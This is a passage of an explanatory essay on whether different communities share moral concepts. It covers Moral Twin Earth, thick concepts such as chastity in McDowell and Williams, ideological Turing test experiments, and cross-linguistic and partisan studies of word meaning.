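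Giving each side its own new word, as was done earlier for the dispute over riba, helps here too. The missionary could say "meek-good" and the islanders "scalp-good". They would agree that the island's best warrior is scalp-good and not meek-good, but they would still disagree about whether to admire him. They would also want to know which new word should now be used the way "good" was. As Hare originally argued, the word is worth arguing over only because both sides use it for the same purpose.

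Some defenders of moral naturalism therefore combine Boyd's account with Hare's. They hold that moral judgments describe natural properties, but the last "ought" a person reaches before acting expresses an attitude. Earthlings and Twin Earthlings can then mean different things by "morally right" and still disagree about what to do.

### Reference through a word's role

A realist can also try to explain why the two peoples refer to the same property. The philosopher Matti Eklund explored one such explanation in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). A concept's normative role is the part it plays in guiding what people do. Perhaps any two concepts with the same normative role refer to the same property, whatever causes people to apply them. If so, Earthlings and Twin Earthlings are talking about one property, and at least one people is wrong about it. A realist could then accept the intuition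 about Moral Twin Earth without giving up moral facts.

The role of a moral word doesn't seem enough to single out a property. The role of "right" is to settle what to do, and either the consequentialist property or the deontological one could fill it. In *Good on Twin Earth*, Geoffrey Sayre-McCord suggests that moral words refer to the kinds that matter normatively, as scientific words refer to the kinds that matter in causal explanations. Realists can accept this because they already believe that some kinds matter more than others, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that there is a fact about which kinds matter more.

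### Alternative normative concepts

If a concept's normative role does not fix what it refers to, two communities could have concepts that share a role but ascribe different properties. In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026), Eklund calls such concepts "conflicting alternatives". For example, Earthlings might have the concept *ought* while Twin Earthlings have a rival concept, *ought-2*. It could then be true that a person on the footbridge ought to push the man and also true that the person ought-2 not to, with neither community mistaken about the facts or logic.

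McPherson, in his review of *Choosing Normative Concepts*, describes the problem as finding out whether our normative concepts are the best ones for the job. This is difficult even to state as a question. If we ask whether we ought to do what we ought to do, the answer is trivially yes, and the same is true if we replace "ought" with a rival concept, "ought-2". If we use one concept to judge the other, we only find out again that they conflict. We seem to want a further question that favours neither, but we have no words for it. So either there are questions that nobody can express, or there is no further question and what we ought to do matters less than people thought.

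The problem is most serious for what Eklund calls ardent realism, which Drake (2020), in a review of the same book, explains as the view that reality itself favors certain ways of valuing and acting. If "ought" has conflicting alternatives, there could be objective truths about what we ought to do, and reality might still not favor our way of acting over the Twin Earthlings', because the truths about what we ought-2 to do would be just as objective. Ordinary moral realism would survive but lose much of its appeal. The problem is less serious for Boyd's realism, because facts about what helps human beings flourish are still facts if another species guides its life by something else.

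*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a response to Timothy Williamson's book *Good as Usual* (2025), presents the problem as a practical one. A visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knew everything about both sets of norms would still have to decide which to consult, because neither kind of moral knowledge would settle that choice.

An ardent realist who accepts that a concept's role fixes its reference can reply that conflicting alternatives are impossible. *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2019), a review in the *Philosophical Review*, recommends that ardent realists instead start from how normativity appears to us, as having its own authority, and ask whether this could fix what normative concepts refer to. Twin Earthlings would presumably find their own norms just as authoritative, so the realist would have to explain why only one of the two impressions is correct, or why both are impressions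 of the same thing.

### What people call immoral

Horgan and Timmons can stipulate that two imaginary peoples use moral words for the same purposes, but researchers have to investigate whether real communities do. Psychologists have mostly studied words for "immoral". Their results don't always show whether people have different concepts or apply the same concept to different acts.

Western theories often treat harm as central to immorality, whereas Confucian thought emphasises civilised behaviour. In *Immorality East and West* (2015), Emma Buchtel and colleagues compared Chinese and Western participants. They collected examples of behaviour from ordinary people so that the results would depend less on what psychologists consider immoral. Two studies, with 609 and 480 participants, examined which behaviours people call immoral. A third, with 443, tested whether these behaviours were better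 described as especially harmful or as uncivilised. Chinese participants were more likely to use the word "immoral" for uncivilised behaviour than for exceptionally harmful behaviour, while Westerners tied immorality closely to harm.

This is clear evidence that Chinese participants and Westerners apply the terms differently. Whether their concepts also differ depends on the translation. Chinese participants may share the Western concept but think incivility is a worse moral failing than Westerners do, just as the islanders may share the missionary's concept of goodness but think well of scalp collectors. Or the Chinese word may mean something closer to "uncivilised".

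Vilius Dranseika, Renatas Berniūnas and Vytis Silius dealt with this difficulty by comparing two words within each language. The usual Mandarin translation of "immoral" is *bu daode*, and *bu wenming* means something like "uncultured" or "uncivilised". In *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, they report that typical examples of *bu daode* and *bu wenming* behaviour largely overlap in mainland Mandarin, while typical examples of immoral and uncultured behaviour differ much more in American English. They also considered and rejected *bu lunli* (roughly "unethical") and *bu hefa* ("illegal") as translations of "immoral".

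These results bear more directly on the concept. They suggest that everyday English separates moral failings from bad manners much more than everyday Mandarin does, whether or not "immoral" means bu daode. But they don't prove that bu daode and bu wenming express a single concept, since two words can apply to the same things and still differ in meaning. A stronger test would measure what Mandarin speakers infer from each word, such as whether a person should feel guilty or merely embarrassed.

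The usual Mongolian translation of "morality" combines two words, *yos* and *surtakhuun*. The anthropologist Caroline Humphrey explains *yos* as accepted order or custom, and *surtakhuun* as something a person has to learn and closer to personal ethics. She thinks Mongolians find morality mainly in the example of particular people and much less in general commands. Western psychologists commonly assume that people everywhere connect "moral" with harm and fairness. Berniūnas (2019), in *Mongolian yos surtakhuun and WEIRD "morality"*, asks whether Mongolian speakers connect their own term with them. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Researchers now cite his study, along with the Chinese ones, as a sign that the boundary between morality and convention may come from Western tradition, though Berniūnas calls his evidence preliminary. His study bears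 on the concept because it asks what people associate with the term, but an association is weaker evidence of meaning than an inference.

An earlier Mongolian study, *Are there different moral domains?* by Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa, avoided the translation problem by not relying on a word for "moral". Following a test devised by the psychologist Elliot Turiel, the researchers counted participants as moralising an act if they thought it wrong whatever the authorities said, and wrong in other places too. They tested acts from Jonathan Haidt's five proposed domains (harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) and found that Mongolians moralised all five.

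This study is about application, because the researchers decided in advance what would count as a moral judgment and then looked at which acts people judged that way. It therefore can't show that Mongolians have a separate concept of morality. A person could think insulting his elders is wrong everywhere without having any word or thought that groups it with theft and excludes bad table manners.

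### Words for good and bad

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka holds that every language has words for "good" and "bad". She counts their meanings among the semantic primes, a small set of meanings that nobody can define in simpler terms and that people can express in any language. Linguists have tested the list of primes against more and more languages. As Wierzbicka recounts in *"Semantic Primitives", fifty years later*, the list had 61 entries in a 2006 book and has had 65 since 2014.

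The psychologist Gerard Saucier and his team found independent evidence that GOOD and BAD are universal when they looked for common human concepts in twelve very different languages, including Afar, from the Horn of Africa, and Wik-Mungkan, from Australia. According to a summary, *Morality and Competence Are Universal Concepts Among Humans* (2016), all twelve had words that translate as "good", "bad", "disobedient" and "ashamed".

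These findings are about concepts because they concern what people can say in each language, not what they praise. But whoever translated an Afar word as "good" had to decide what justified the translation, just as the missionary did. If the reason was that speakers use the word to praise all sorts of things, the findings show that words of general praise are very widespread, and Hare would count this as a shared concept of goodness. Boyd would still want to know what regulates the use of each word, which a dictionary doesn't record.

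Wierzbicka's GOOD is also much broader than moral goodness, because people can apply it to weather, knives and dates. She accepts that many non-Western languages have no separate word for "moral", so a community can have her concepts GOOD and BAD without distinguishing moral good and bad from other kinds. Her list of primes doesn't include "ought", so the case for a universal concept of obligation is weaker than the case for a universal concept of goodness.

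NSM Approach, a website about Wierzbicka's method, summarises a thesis on value words in fifteen languages, such as Arabic, Ewe, Korean and Arrernte. In many of them, including English, "bad" has a narrower range of meaning than "good". The thesis also compares "right" across five of the languages and concludes that the concept depends on language. Horgan and Timmons gave the Twin Earthlings words for both "good" and "right", so they may have assumed more common ground between the two peoples than exists among all human communities.

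## Whether an outsider can grasp a moral concept without accepting it

Calling a woman "good" praises her but conveys almost nothing about what she does, whereas calling her "chaste" also describes her sexual conduct. Chastity is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, this combination has interested philosophers since the mid-twentieth century, partly because it bears on whether facts and values are distinct. It also matters for understanding between worldviews, because if nobody can apply "chaste" correctly without valuing chastity, people who reject the ideal can't fully understand those who hold it.

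Suppose a sociologist with no religion spends a year in a conservative Catholic parish and tries to define chastity. New cases keep forcing her to revise her definition. She first guesses that being chaste means not having sex. The parishioners correct her, because they call a faithful married couple chaste, but not a bachelor who spends his evenings with pornography. She then reads Augustine, who held that the women whom the Goths raped when they sacked Rome in 410 were still chaste, because chastity belongs to the mind.

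### McDowell's argument

Non-cognitivists such as Hare divide a moral concept into two parts, a description of certain conduct and an attitude to it, such as approval. According to Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations*, they think people can master the descriptive part independently of the evaluation.

John McDowell attacked this idea in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). If the two parts can always be separated, the parishioners must be responding to some feature of conduct that anyone could describe without mentioning what they admire. The sociologist could learn to spot this feature and predict what the parishioners would say about any new case, without trying to understand their admiration. McDowell saw no reason to think such a feature always exists. The married couple, the bachelor and Augustine's women fit many descriptions,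 just as the start of a number series fits many formulas. The parishioners may agree about the next case only because they share a sense of what matters about sex. Philosophers call a concept "shapeless" if nobody could state what its instances have in common without evaluating them.

An engaged couple in the parish might share a flat to save rent but sleep in separate rooms. A list of forbidden acts wouldn't cover their case. A parishioner might ask whether they are exposing themselves to temptation, but the sociologist would think to ask that only if she had some idea of what chastity is for.

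McDowell concludes only that the sociologist may have to make sense of the parishioners' admiration for chastity, not that she has to share it. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith later objected that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples, so the examples must have some pattern in common. McDowell could reply that only someone who understands the evaluation can see the pattern. It is partly an empirical question whether a person, or a language model trained to imitate a community, could learn the pattern from enough examples alone.

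### Attempts to separate description from evaluation

Simon Blackburn replied to McDowell in the same volume that the things people find funny may have nothing in common except that people laugh at them, but we needn't conclude that people who laugh are detecting a special property of funniness. The parishioners' cases might likewise have only a reaction in common, and non-cognitivists already think evaluation is a reaction. This reply defends non-cognitivism but doesn't help the sociologist, who would still have to understand the reaction to predict it.

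Blackburn also thought that critics need to separate the two parts. In *Ruling Passions* (1998), he discusses men who call women "cute". A critic who wants to say that these men have noticed real features and reacted to them badly must be able to tell the features from the reaction. Similarly, a critic of the parish might accept that certain women live as the parish describes, but object to praising them for it.

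Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka (2009) accepted much of what McDowell said but still offered a way to separate a concept's evaluative and descriptive parts. Applied to chastity, their analysis would be roughly that a person is chaste if certain features of her sexual conduct, which the definition does not list, make her good. This definition contains only a thin evaluation and a general description of the subject matter. But the evaluation determines which features count, so the sociologist has to find out what the parishioners think is good in sexual conduct before she can apply the word as they do.

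In *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), Pekka Väyrynen doubts that the evaluation is part of a thick word's meaning and argues that speakers usually convey it by implication. People who see nothing wrong with open sexuality often avoid the word "lewd", even to say that a show is *not* lewd. Asking "Is she chaste?" similarly suggests that chastity matters, although a question doesn't assert anything. Väyrynen also argues that shapelessness has nothing in particular to do with values. It is hard to say what makes something furniture without using the word "furniture" or a near synonym, yet nobody thinks that "furniture" expresses a moral outlook.

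Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that those who hold that thick concepts can't be taken apart must also accept some controversial views: shapelessness and, through it, a radical holism and particularism. Particularism is the view that a feature that counts in favour of one act may count against another.

The sociologist can leave much of this dispute to the philosophers. Elstein and Hurka analyze the concept into descriptive and evaluative parts, while McDowell doubts that the two can be separated. On both accounts, she has to work out what the parishioners admire and why, but she does not have to admire it herself.

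### Williams's observer

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams calls thick concepts both "world-guided" and "action-guiding". A parishioner who learns that a friend is having an affair stops calling him chaste, so the facts guide how the parishioner uses the word. Applying the word also gives people reasons to act, though other reasons may outweigh them.

Williams thought an observer could follow and anticipate how people use a thick concept, and even join in their discussions, without sharing their values. But she has to "grasp imaginatively its evaluative point", and can't treat the concept as a strange way of sorting neutral facts. This is a weaker requirement than MacIntyre's second first language, because she never has to speak as a member of the community.

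Williams then asks whether insiders know things using such a concept. He imagines a "hypertraditional" society, whose members all use the same thick concepts and never reflect on them. Suppose one member believes that a boy is chaste. The believer knows this if it is true and he would have believed something else had the facts been different. He can meet the second condition, since he would withdraw his judgment if he heard about an affair. It is harder to show that the judgment can be true. If the observer admits that it is true, she seems committed to calling the boy chaste herself, which she isn't willing to do.

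Williams answers with an example of school slang. The pupils call one of their buildings "Weeds", and only pupils may use the name. An outsider can't properly say that Robertson is at Weeds, but she can say that a pupil who said so was telling the truth. In the same way, the sociologist can accept that the priest spoke truly when he called someone chaste, though she wouldn't use the word herself.

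The comparison isn't perfect, because the outsider can refer to the building in another way and so state the same fact, whereas Williams admits that the observer of a thick concept has no independent term that picks out the same things. In *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, Moore (2003) suggests a comparison with tense. In 1950 people knew that nobody had ever walked on the moon. We can see that they knew it, but we can no longer truly make the same judgment because we live later. Moore adds that people can mention a concept without using it, much as someone can say that "cats" has four letters without saying anything about cats. In this way, the sociologist can explain what the priest knows without calling anyone chaste herself.

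Elsewhere Moore distinguishes between an engaged and a disengaged grasp of a concept. Someone with a disengaged grasp can recognise when the concept applies and understand people who apply it. Someone with an engaged grasp is also prepared to apply it in her own thinking and live by it. A disengaged grasp is therefore close to fluent use without endorsement. The priest has an engaged grasp of chastity and the sociologist has a disengaged one. A parishioner who loses his faith may move from an engaged grasp to a disengaged one.

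### Whether reflection destroys knowledge

Williams thought a whole society could lose its engaged grasp of a concept. When people ask whether chastity is a good standard for judging one another, some of them stop wanting to use it. They can then no longer judge in earnest that somebody is chaste, so they lose the knowledge they used to express with the word. Williams concluded that "in ethics, reflection can destroy knowledge". He didn't think reflection supplies much ethical knowledge in return. Vague beliefs may survive it, such as the belief that one needs a special reason to kill someone, but they don't amount to a system of ethics. Moore quotes him as saying that modern societies have given up, lost hold of or drifted away from chastity over the past two centuries or less.

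Moore considers an objection based on Williams's own book about Descartes. If two people with different thick concepts both have knowledge, there must be a coherent account of how their judgments fit into one world. Giving this account requires reflection, so it seems their knowledge must survive reflection after all. Moore replies that whoever gives the account only needs to acknowledge that each of them knows something, and doesn't have to share their knowledge.

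This reply works if the insiders' judgments are true, but that isn't obvious for chastity. Williams accepts that outsiders can reject claims about magic as false, because these are causal claims. When the priest calls someone chaste, he may similarly imply that sex outside marriage is wrong, which the sociologist thinks is false. Williams replies that people who never reflect on their values haven't taken a position on such general questions, so their everyday judgments don't imply one. That may be right for his imaginary society. But Catholics have been writing about why chastity is good for everyone since long before Augustine, so it is hard to see how their judgments could avoid implying a position. Williams himself notes that many traditional societies reflect on their values to some degree.

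Williams also held that people can't recover a lost concept while they keep reflecting on it, though Moore is more doubtful. Some adults take up chastity after years of reading its critics, which seems to count against Williams. He could say that these converts have acquired a new, more self-conscious concept, but he would then need a way to distinguish it from the old one.

### Real and notional confrontations

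An outsider who understands an outlook very well without accepting it may still be unable to adopt it. Williams used this point in *The Truth in Relativism*, a paper from the 1970s, to ask when it makes sense to judge another outlook right or wrong.

He calls an outlook a real option for a group if its members already hold it or could go over to it. To go over to it, they must be able to live by it without losing their hold on reality or deceiving themselves on a large scale. They must also be able to compare it rationally with their old outlook and acknowledge the change in light of that comparison. Two outlooks are in real confrontation when some group has both as real options. The confrontation is notional when people know about both outlooks but at least one isn't a real option for them.

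The parish's outlook is a real option for the sociologist, even if she is unlikely to convert, but the Roman ideal of chastity is not a real option for a classicist today. In Roman legend, the noblewoman Lucretia killed herself after a prince raped her, so that no unchaste woman could use her example as an excuse for living, and Romans admired her for centuries. A classicist could learn to predict which women a Roman would have praised, but she could not live by the ideal herself, because the households and the kind of family honour it depended on no longer exist. Williams's own example of an outlook that is no longer a real option is someone in 1930s Nuremberg trying to live as a Teutonic Knight.

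Williams thought there is little point in calling another outlook right or wrong in a notional confrontation, where that outlook isn't a real option for us. Moore explains that Williams called this a "relativism of distance" and did not extend it to science, where an outlook is right or wrong however distant the society that held it. Phlogiston theory isn't a real option for chemists today either, but they can still say it is false.

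The relativism of distance doesn't require people to tolerate one another's values. Williams thought it incoherent to derive a universal duty of tolerance from relativism, because the duty would itself be a moral claim that applies to every society. People can also condemn a practice without sharing the concepts of those who take part in it. In Williams's example, visitors meet a people who practise human sacrifice. The visitors don't think of the ritual as its participants do, but they can see that a captive is being deliberately killed, which is enough for their horror to make sense.

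The distinction explains why few people argue against Roman sexual ethics while many argue with the Catholic Church. It works less well for Roman slavery. Nobody today could live as a Roman slave-owner did, yet it doesn't seem pointless to call Roman slavery unjust. Williams allowed that justice might be an exception.

### Imitation as a test

If outsiders can have a disengaged grasp of a concept, a test should be able to detect it. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. EA Forum's *Ideological Turing test* defines it as a test of whether a person can state opposing views as clearly and persuasively as their proponents do. In the usual version, people argue for a view they reject, and those who hold it judge whether the arguments are sincere.

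Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, ran a British version with 600 writers, 100 on each side of three topics: veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each writer gave three reasons for their own position and three an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated how strongly they agreed with these reasons on a scale from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written them.

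A reason passed the absolute test if a rater on the imitated side chose "agree" or "strongly agree". It passed the relative test if the rating was at least as high as that side's average rating of its own members' reasons, rounded to the nearest point on the scale.

| Writers imitating the other side | Raters | Passed, absolute | Passed, relative | Mean rating of imitations | Mean rating of raters' own side |
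|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 71% | 71% | 5.81 | 6.00 |
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 32% | 71% | 4.46 | 4.49 |
| Vaccine opponents | Vaccine supporters | 54% | 54% | 5.21 | 5.96 |
| Vaccine supporters | Vaccine opponents | 49% | 54% | 5.00 | 5.57 |
| Brexit Leavers | Remainers | 46% | 64% | 4.88 | 5.12 |
| Brexit Remainers | Leavers | 44% | 66% | 4.97 | 5.23 |

Imitations scored a little below genuine reasons in every group, with the largest gap when opponents of vaccines imitated supporters. Non-vegans gave their own side's reasons an average of 4.49, which rounds down to 4, or "neither agree nor disagree". Vegans therefore reached a relative pass rate of 71 per cent partly because their imitations passed even when a non-vegan was indifferent to them.

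The raters also never judged whether anyone was sincere. Before the raters saw the reasons, the researchers removed insults and changed third-person statements to the first person, so writers whose contempt would have given them away could still pass. For example, one writer described opponents of vaccines as "idiots" who think they will become magnetic, and the raters saw a first-person version without the insult.

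Brand and colleagues expected people who often discuss a topic with opponents to be better at imitating them, but found no evidence of this. On the absolute test for veganism, people who had more of these discussions did worse. Writers who passed were more likely to think well of their opponents, though the size of the difference depended on the topic and the test. For veganism, 70 per cent of writers who passed the absolute test disagreed that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44 per cent of those who failed. On the relative test, the figures were 58 and 56 per cent.

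Readers did have to judge sincerity in a 2019 American experiment, described in Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*. In it, 902 Democrats and Republicans each wrote at least 100 words. Half explained why they belonged to their own party, and half pretended to belong to the party they opposed. Another 746 people read a mixture of real and fake statements and were offered a bonus for telling them apart. They did no better than chance, even when the statements claimed to come from their own party. Strong partisans wrote fakes as convincing as those of moderates.

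The fakes may have been very good, or readers may have been very bad at spotting them. A statistical model classified about 70 per cent of the statements correctly, so the fakes differed from the real ones in ways that readers missed. Readers also tended to believe whatever they read.

Imitators don't always succeed. Econlib recounts a 1972 study, done during the Vietnam War, in which American students who supported the war and students who opposed it wrote statements for both sides. Each side rejected more of the statements opponents had written in imitation of its view than of those its own members had written. Experimental History also cites work by Mike Yeomans, who found people poor at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare, the American health insurance law. There are too few studies to say whether success depends on the topic or the task.

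### What a convincing imitation proves

People who pass these tests know what reasons the other side gives. This knowledge is useful, especially for persuading opponents by appealing to their values, but it requires less than fluent use of the other side's concepts. A writer can pass by repeating phrases heard on the news. This is especially true of the British test, because people are likely to agree with a reason that many on their side already repeat.

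The two sides in these experiments also shared most of their concepts. Remainers and Leavers mean much the same by "border" and "trade", so a Remainer who imitates a Leaver mostly has to express different opinions, whereas the sociologist has to learn a new concept. After a week in the parish, she could write a convincing hundred words on why chastity matters, long before she could judge the case of the engaged couple.

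A conversation is harder to fake than a written test, because the other person can ask something unexpected. Experimental History tells the story of Ron Stallworth, a Black police officer in Colorado Springs who joined the Ku Klux Klan in 1978. He talked to its members by telephone while a white colleague met them in person, and by the end the local chapter wanted to put him in charge. He couldn't have prepared every answer, so his case is better evidence than any of the written tests that someone can use a community's concepts fluently while rejecting its values. But the Klansmen were probably not trying to expose him. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had 203 participants defend their own or the opposite side, in a debate or in writing. The study aimed to reduce hostility between opponents, not to measure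 how well they understand each other.

A more direct test of the sociologist would use twenty situations that the parish has never discussed. She would predict whether the parishioners would call the person in each situation chaste, and each parishioner would judge the same situations separately. Since they won't all agree, she should count as fluent if she matches them about as often as they match one another. Another outsider could take the same test after seeing only a list of the parish's past verdicts, without hearing anyone explain what they admire. If McDowell is right about chastity, the second outsider should do noticeably worse.

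## How much word meanings differ between people and cultures

To judge whether the sociologist has become fluent in the parish's concept of chastity, we would need to know how often the parishioners agree with one another about it. Psychologists and linguists have measured this kind of agreement for many ordinary words, both within and between languages.

### Finches and presidents

For *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues asked 1,799 Americans to compare either animals or politicians. Each person was given one target, such as a penguin, and saw every possible pair of the other nine animals. For each pair, they chose the one more similar to the target. The following table shows how such choices can be converted into a distance, using five questions and three invented people.

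| Which is more like a penguin? | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken or whale | chicken | whale | chicken |
| Eagle or seal | eagle | seal | seal |
| Robin or salmon | robin | salmon | robin |
| Ostrich or dolphin | ostrich | dolphin | ostrich |
| Whale or salmon | whale | whale | whale |

A simple measure of distance is the share of questions that two people answer differently. Ann and Ben differ on four of the five, so the distance between them is 0.8. The distance between Ann and Cara is 0.2. Ann answers according to the kind of animal, while Ben answers mostly according to where it lives. Both may know that a penguin is a bird that swims, so even a distance of 0.8 doesn't prove that they disagree about penguins.

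The real participants answered each of 36 questions twice, and gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases. Two people with identical views would therefore differ on about 12 per cent of the questions through inconsistency alone. One difference in five questions, as between Ann and Cara, is almost no evidence that their views differ.

Marti and colleagues used a statistical model to group people who gave similar answers. The model balances keeping the number of groups small against predicting each person's answers accurately, and it allows for inconsistent answers. It found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. A method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed gave estimates of up to 50 groups in the whole population for some words. Marti and colleagues treat each group as having its own version of the concept, and conclude that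 even common nouns have at least ten to thirty versions. They estimate that two random people have a 14 to 70 per cent chance of sharing a version for the animals and a 13 to 33 per cent chance for the politicians.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered questions such as "Is a finch smart?", and the model found similar numbers of groups. Most people agreed that seals are slippery, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

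These are groups of answers, and calling them versions of a concept is a further inference, which is hardest to accept for the politicians. Everyone who answered questions about Donald Trump had the same man in mind, and a voter who finds him interesting can argue with one who doesn't. The politicians may have more groups only because Americans disagree more about them than about animals. Even for the animals, the versions can't differ much in ways that matter in conversation, since, as *Mind Melds* (2024) observes, people who speak the same language mostly understand one another.

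The experiment doesn't provide a baseline for the sociologist either. Marti and colleagues report that agreement between people averaged 50 per cent, with a low of 33 per cent for one word. These figures can't be simple rates of agreement, because when people choose between the same two answers, random pairs agree about half the time or more, however opinion is split.

Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer as they did. On average, they guessed about two thirds whether the true figure was close to zero or close to 80 per cent, and guessed higher only for answers that nearly everyone gave. Two thirds was slightly too low for people whose answer was fairly popular, but far too high for those in a small minority, most of whom thought they were in the majority. Someone with no idea what other people think might make the same guess every time, so the result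 is better evidence of ignorance than of a general tendency to overestimate agreement. This ignorance matters because people who don't know that their use of a word is unusual have no reason to explain it.

### Translated words and their neighbours

Researchers who compare many languages use written text, because asking speakers of dozens of languages 36 questions about each of a thousand words would be impractical. A computer program gives each word a list of numbers, called an embedding, based on the words that appear near it. Words in similar contexts get similar lists, so the program can measure how close any two words are.

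Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, used embeddings to test whether translated words have the same neighbours. In English, the words closest to "beautiful" include "colourful", "love" and "delicate", with similarities of 0.55, 0.53 and 0.51. Their French translations are further from *beau*, at 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20. Thompson and colleagues compared up to 100 neighbours and correlated the similarities in one language with those in the other. They then repeated this starting from the neighbours of *beau*, and averaged the two correlations. "Beautiful" and *beau* match badly, while "Tuesday" and Danish *tirsdag* match well because the closest words in both languages are other days of the week, followed by times of day and months.

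This method avoids counting beliefs one by one, but it doesn't fully escape Fodor and Lepore's demand for shared reference points, because it needs a dictionary to pair up the neighbours. (Other researchers have tried to match whole vocabularies without one.)

Thompson and colleagues applied the method to 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages, using each language's version of Wikipedia. Words for quantity, time and kinship matched best, and words for the house, basic actions and motion matched worst. "Feather" and "branch" scored only 0.12, compared with 0.37 for "dog" and 0.42 for "food". When the researchers compared English with itself, using two different collections of text, the average was only 0.53, so the scores are not percentages of shared meaning, and 0.37 for "dog" is a fairly good match.

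The researchers found no relation between how well a word's meaning matches across languages and how concrete the word is, that is, how far it refers to things people can see and touch. They think number and kinship words match well because they form tightly organised systems. In communities that count in tens, for example, the words for "five" and "ten" are related in much the same way. Differences in how languages build numbers still affect how well the words match. Danish has irregular number words left over from counting in twenties, and these match other languages less well than its other number words do.

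Word meanings also matched better between more similar cultures. Thompson and colleagues compared 39 societies on 92 non-linguistic traits, such as how people get their food and organise marriage. Cultural similarity still predicted how well meanings matched after they allowed for geographical distance and the history of the languages. The relation was strongest for words about food and drink, time and animals, but they found no reliable one for emotions, motion and basic actions. They filled gaps in the cultural data with statistical estimates, which were right 74 per cent of the time when tested.

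This pattern is good evidence that the mismatches aren't just noise, but it may not be evidence about meaning, because similar cultures also write about similar things. If one country's Wikipedia mentions feathers mainly in articles about birds and another's mainly in articles about costume, "feather" will have different neighbours even if people in both countries use the word for the same things. Thompson and colleagues got similar results from film subtitles, so the findings don't depend on encyclopedias alone. Their scores had a correlation of 0.33 with people's ratings of how similar Dutch words are to their English translations, so the method captures something about meaning but misses a lot.

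Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found that languages differ less in how they organise words within a subject than in how they relate one subject to another. According to the University of Chicago's *New large-scale data study offers linguistic insight into cross-cultural thinking and communication*, they also found that concrete meanings such as "hand" and "tree" vary less than abstract ones such as "democracy" and "truth". This conflicts with Thompson and colleagues' result on concreteness. Thompson's team used mostly everyday words that are easy to translate, which may have made any difference harder to see. *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* (2026) adds climate to the possible influences.

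### One word for two emotions

Persian uses *ænduh* for both grief and regret, and a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, uses *dard* for both grief and anxiety. Linguists call this use of one word for two concepts colexification, and often take it as a sign that speakers find the concepts similar. Jackson, Watts and colleagues, in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (2019), looked for colexifications among 24 emotion concepts in a database of 2,474 languages.

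Researchers drew a network for each of 20 language families, linking two emotions whenever a language in that family had one word for both. They then divided each network into clusters of closely linked emotions and scored how well the clusters matched between each pair of families. A score of 1 means identical clusters, and 0 means they match no better than chance. The average score was 0.09 for emotions, compared with 0.35 for colours. Families that were geographically closer had more similar clusters. Anxiety was associated with fear in the Tai-Kadai languages of Southeast Asia and southern China, but with grief and regret in the Austroasiatic languages.

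Across the families, pleasant and unpleasant emotions rarely appeared in the same cluster, and emotions that excite the body tended to be separate from those that don't. Exceptions include some Austronesian languages that use one word for pity and love.

Five years later, two of Jackson's co-authors helped repeat the comparison with colours. Tjuka, Forkel and List (2024), in *Universal and cultural factors shape body part vocabularies*, used 1,028 language varieties and longer lists of 62 emotions and 21 colours. Emotions now scored 0.16 and colours 0.14, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Tjuka and colleagues suggest that the additional concepts may explain the change, but they also warn that the networks contain few links, because most languages don't use one word for any given pair of emotions. Emotion words do seem to vary a good deal between language families, but it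 isn't clear that they vary more than colour words.

Colexification, the use of one word for two meanings, is also weak evidence that speakers treat those meanings as one concept. English speakers don't confuse interest on a loan with interest in a subject. Thompson and colleagues found that a measure based on colexification explained less than a sixth as much of the variation in the Dutch-English ratings as their own measure did. A Persian speaker may well think of grief as closer to regret than a Dargwa speaker does, but asking them would be a better way to find out than relying on colexification.

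### Democrats and Republicans

Researchers have recently used embeddings to compare political groups that speak the same language. For *When Words Divide*, Yitzchak, Lavie and Rabinovich (2026) collected about 85 million words written between 2008 and 2023 on left-wing and right-wing American Reddit forums. They labelled each of 850 political words by the side that used it, so the left's "lockdown" and the right's "lockdown" counted as two words, and then trained one embedding model on all the text from each period. The distance between a word's two embeddings is 0 if both sides use it in the same contexts.

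Over the full period, the distance between the left's and right's uses of "lockdown" was 0.367, compared with 0.143 for "wars". The neighbours of "lockdown" included "mandates" and "draconian" on the right, and "hospitalizations" and "airborne" on the left. The two sides' uses moved steadily apart for 119 of the 850 words and closer together for only 5. But Yitzchak and colleagues didn't compare the political words with ordinary ones such as "kitchen". If the uses of ordinary words also drifted apart, the trend may have come from changes in who was posting or what they posted about. The right-wing forums also supplied about ten times as much text as the left-wing ones.

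*Frankly Speaking* (Robinette, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,420 newsletters that members of Congress sent between 2010 and 2025, using a separate model trained for each party and year. Because two models trained on different texts will place even an identically used word some distance apart, the researchers ranked each election word's distance among those of 100 words that were about equally common. Most election words were no more divisive than ordinary ones, and "election" itself never rose above the middle of the ranking. The clearest exception was "certification", which rose from the 18th percentile in its first three years to the 72nd in its last three.

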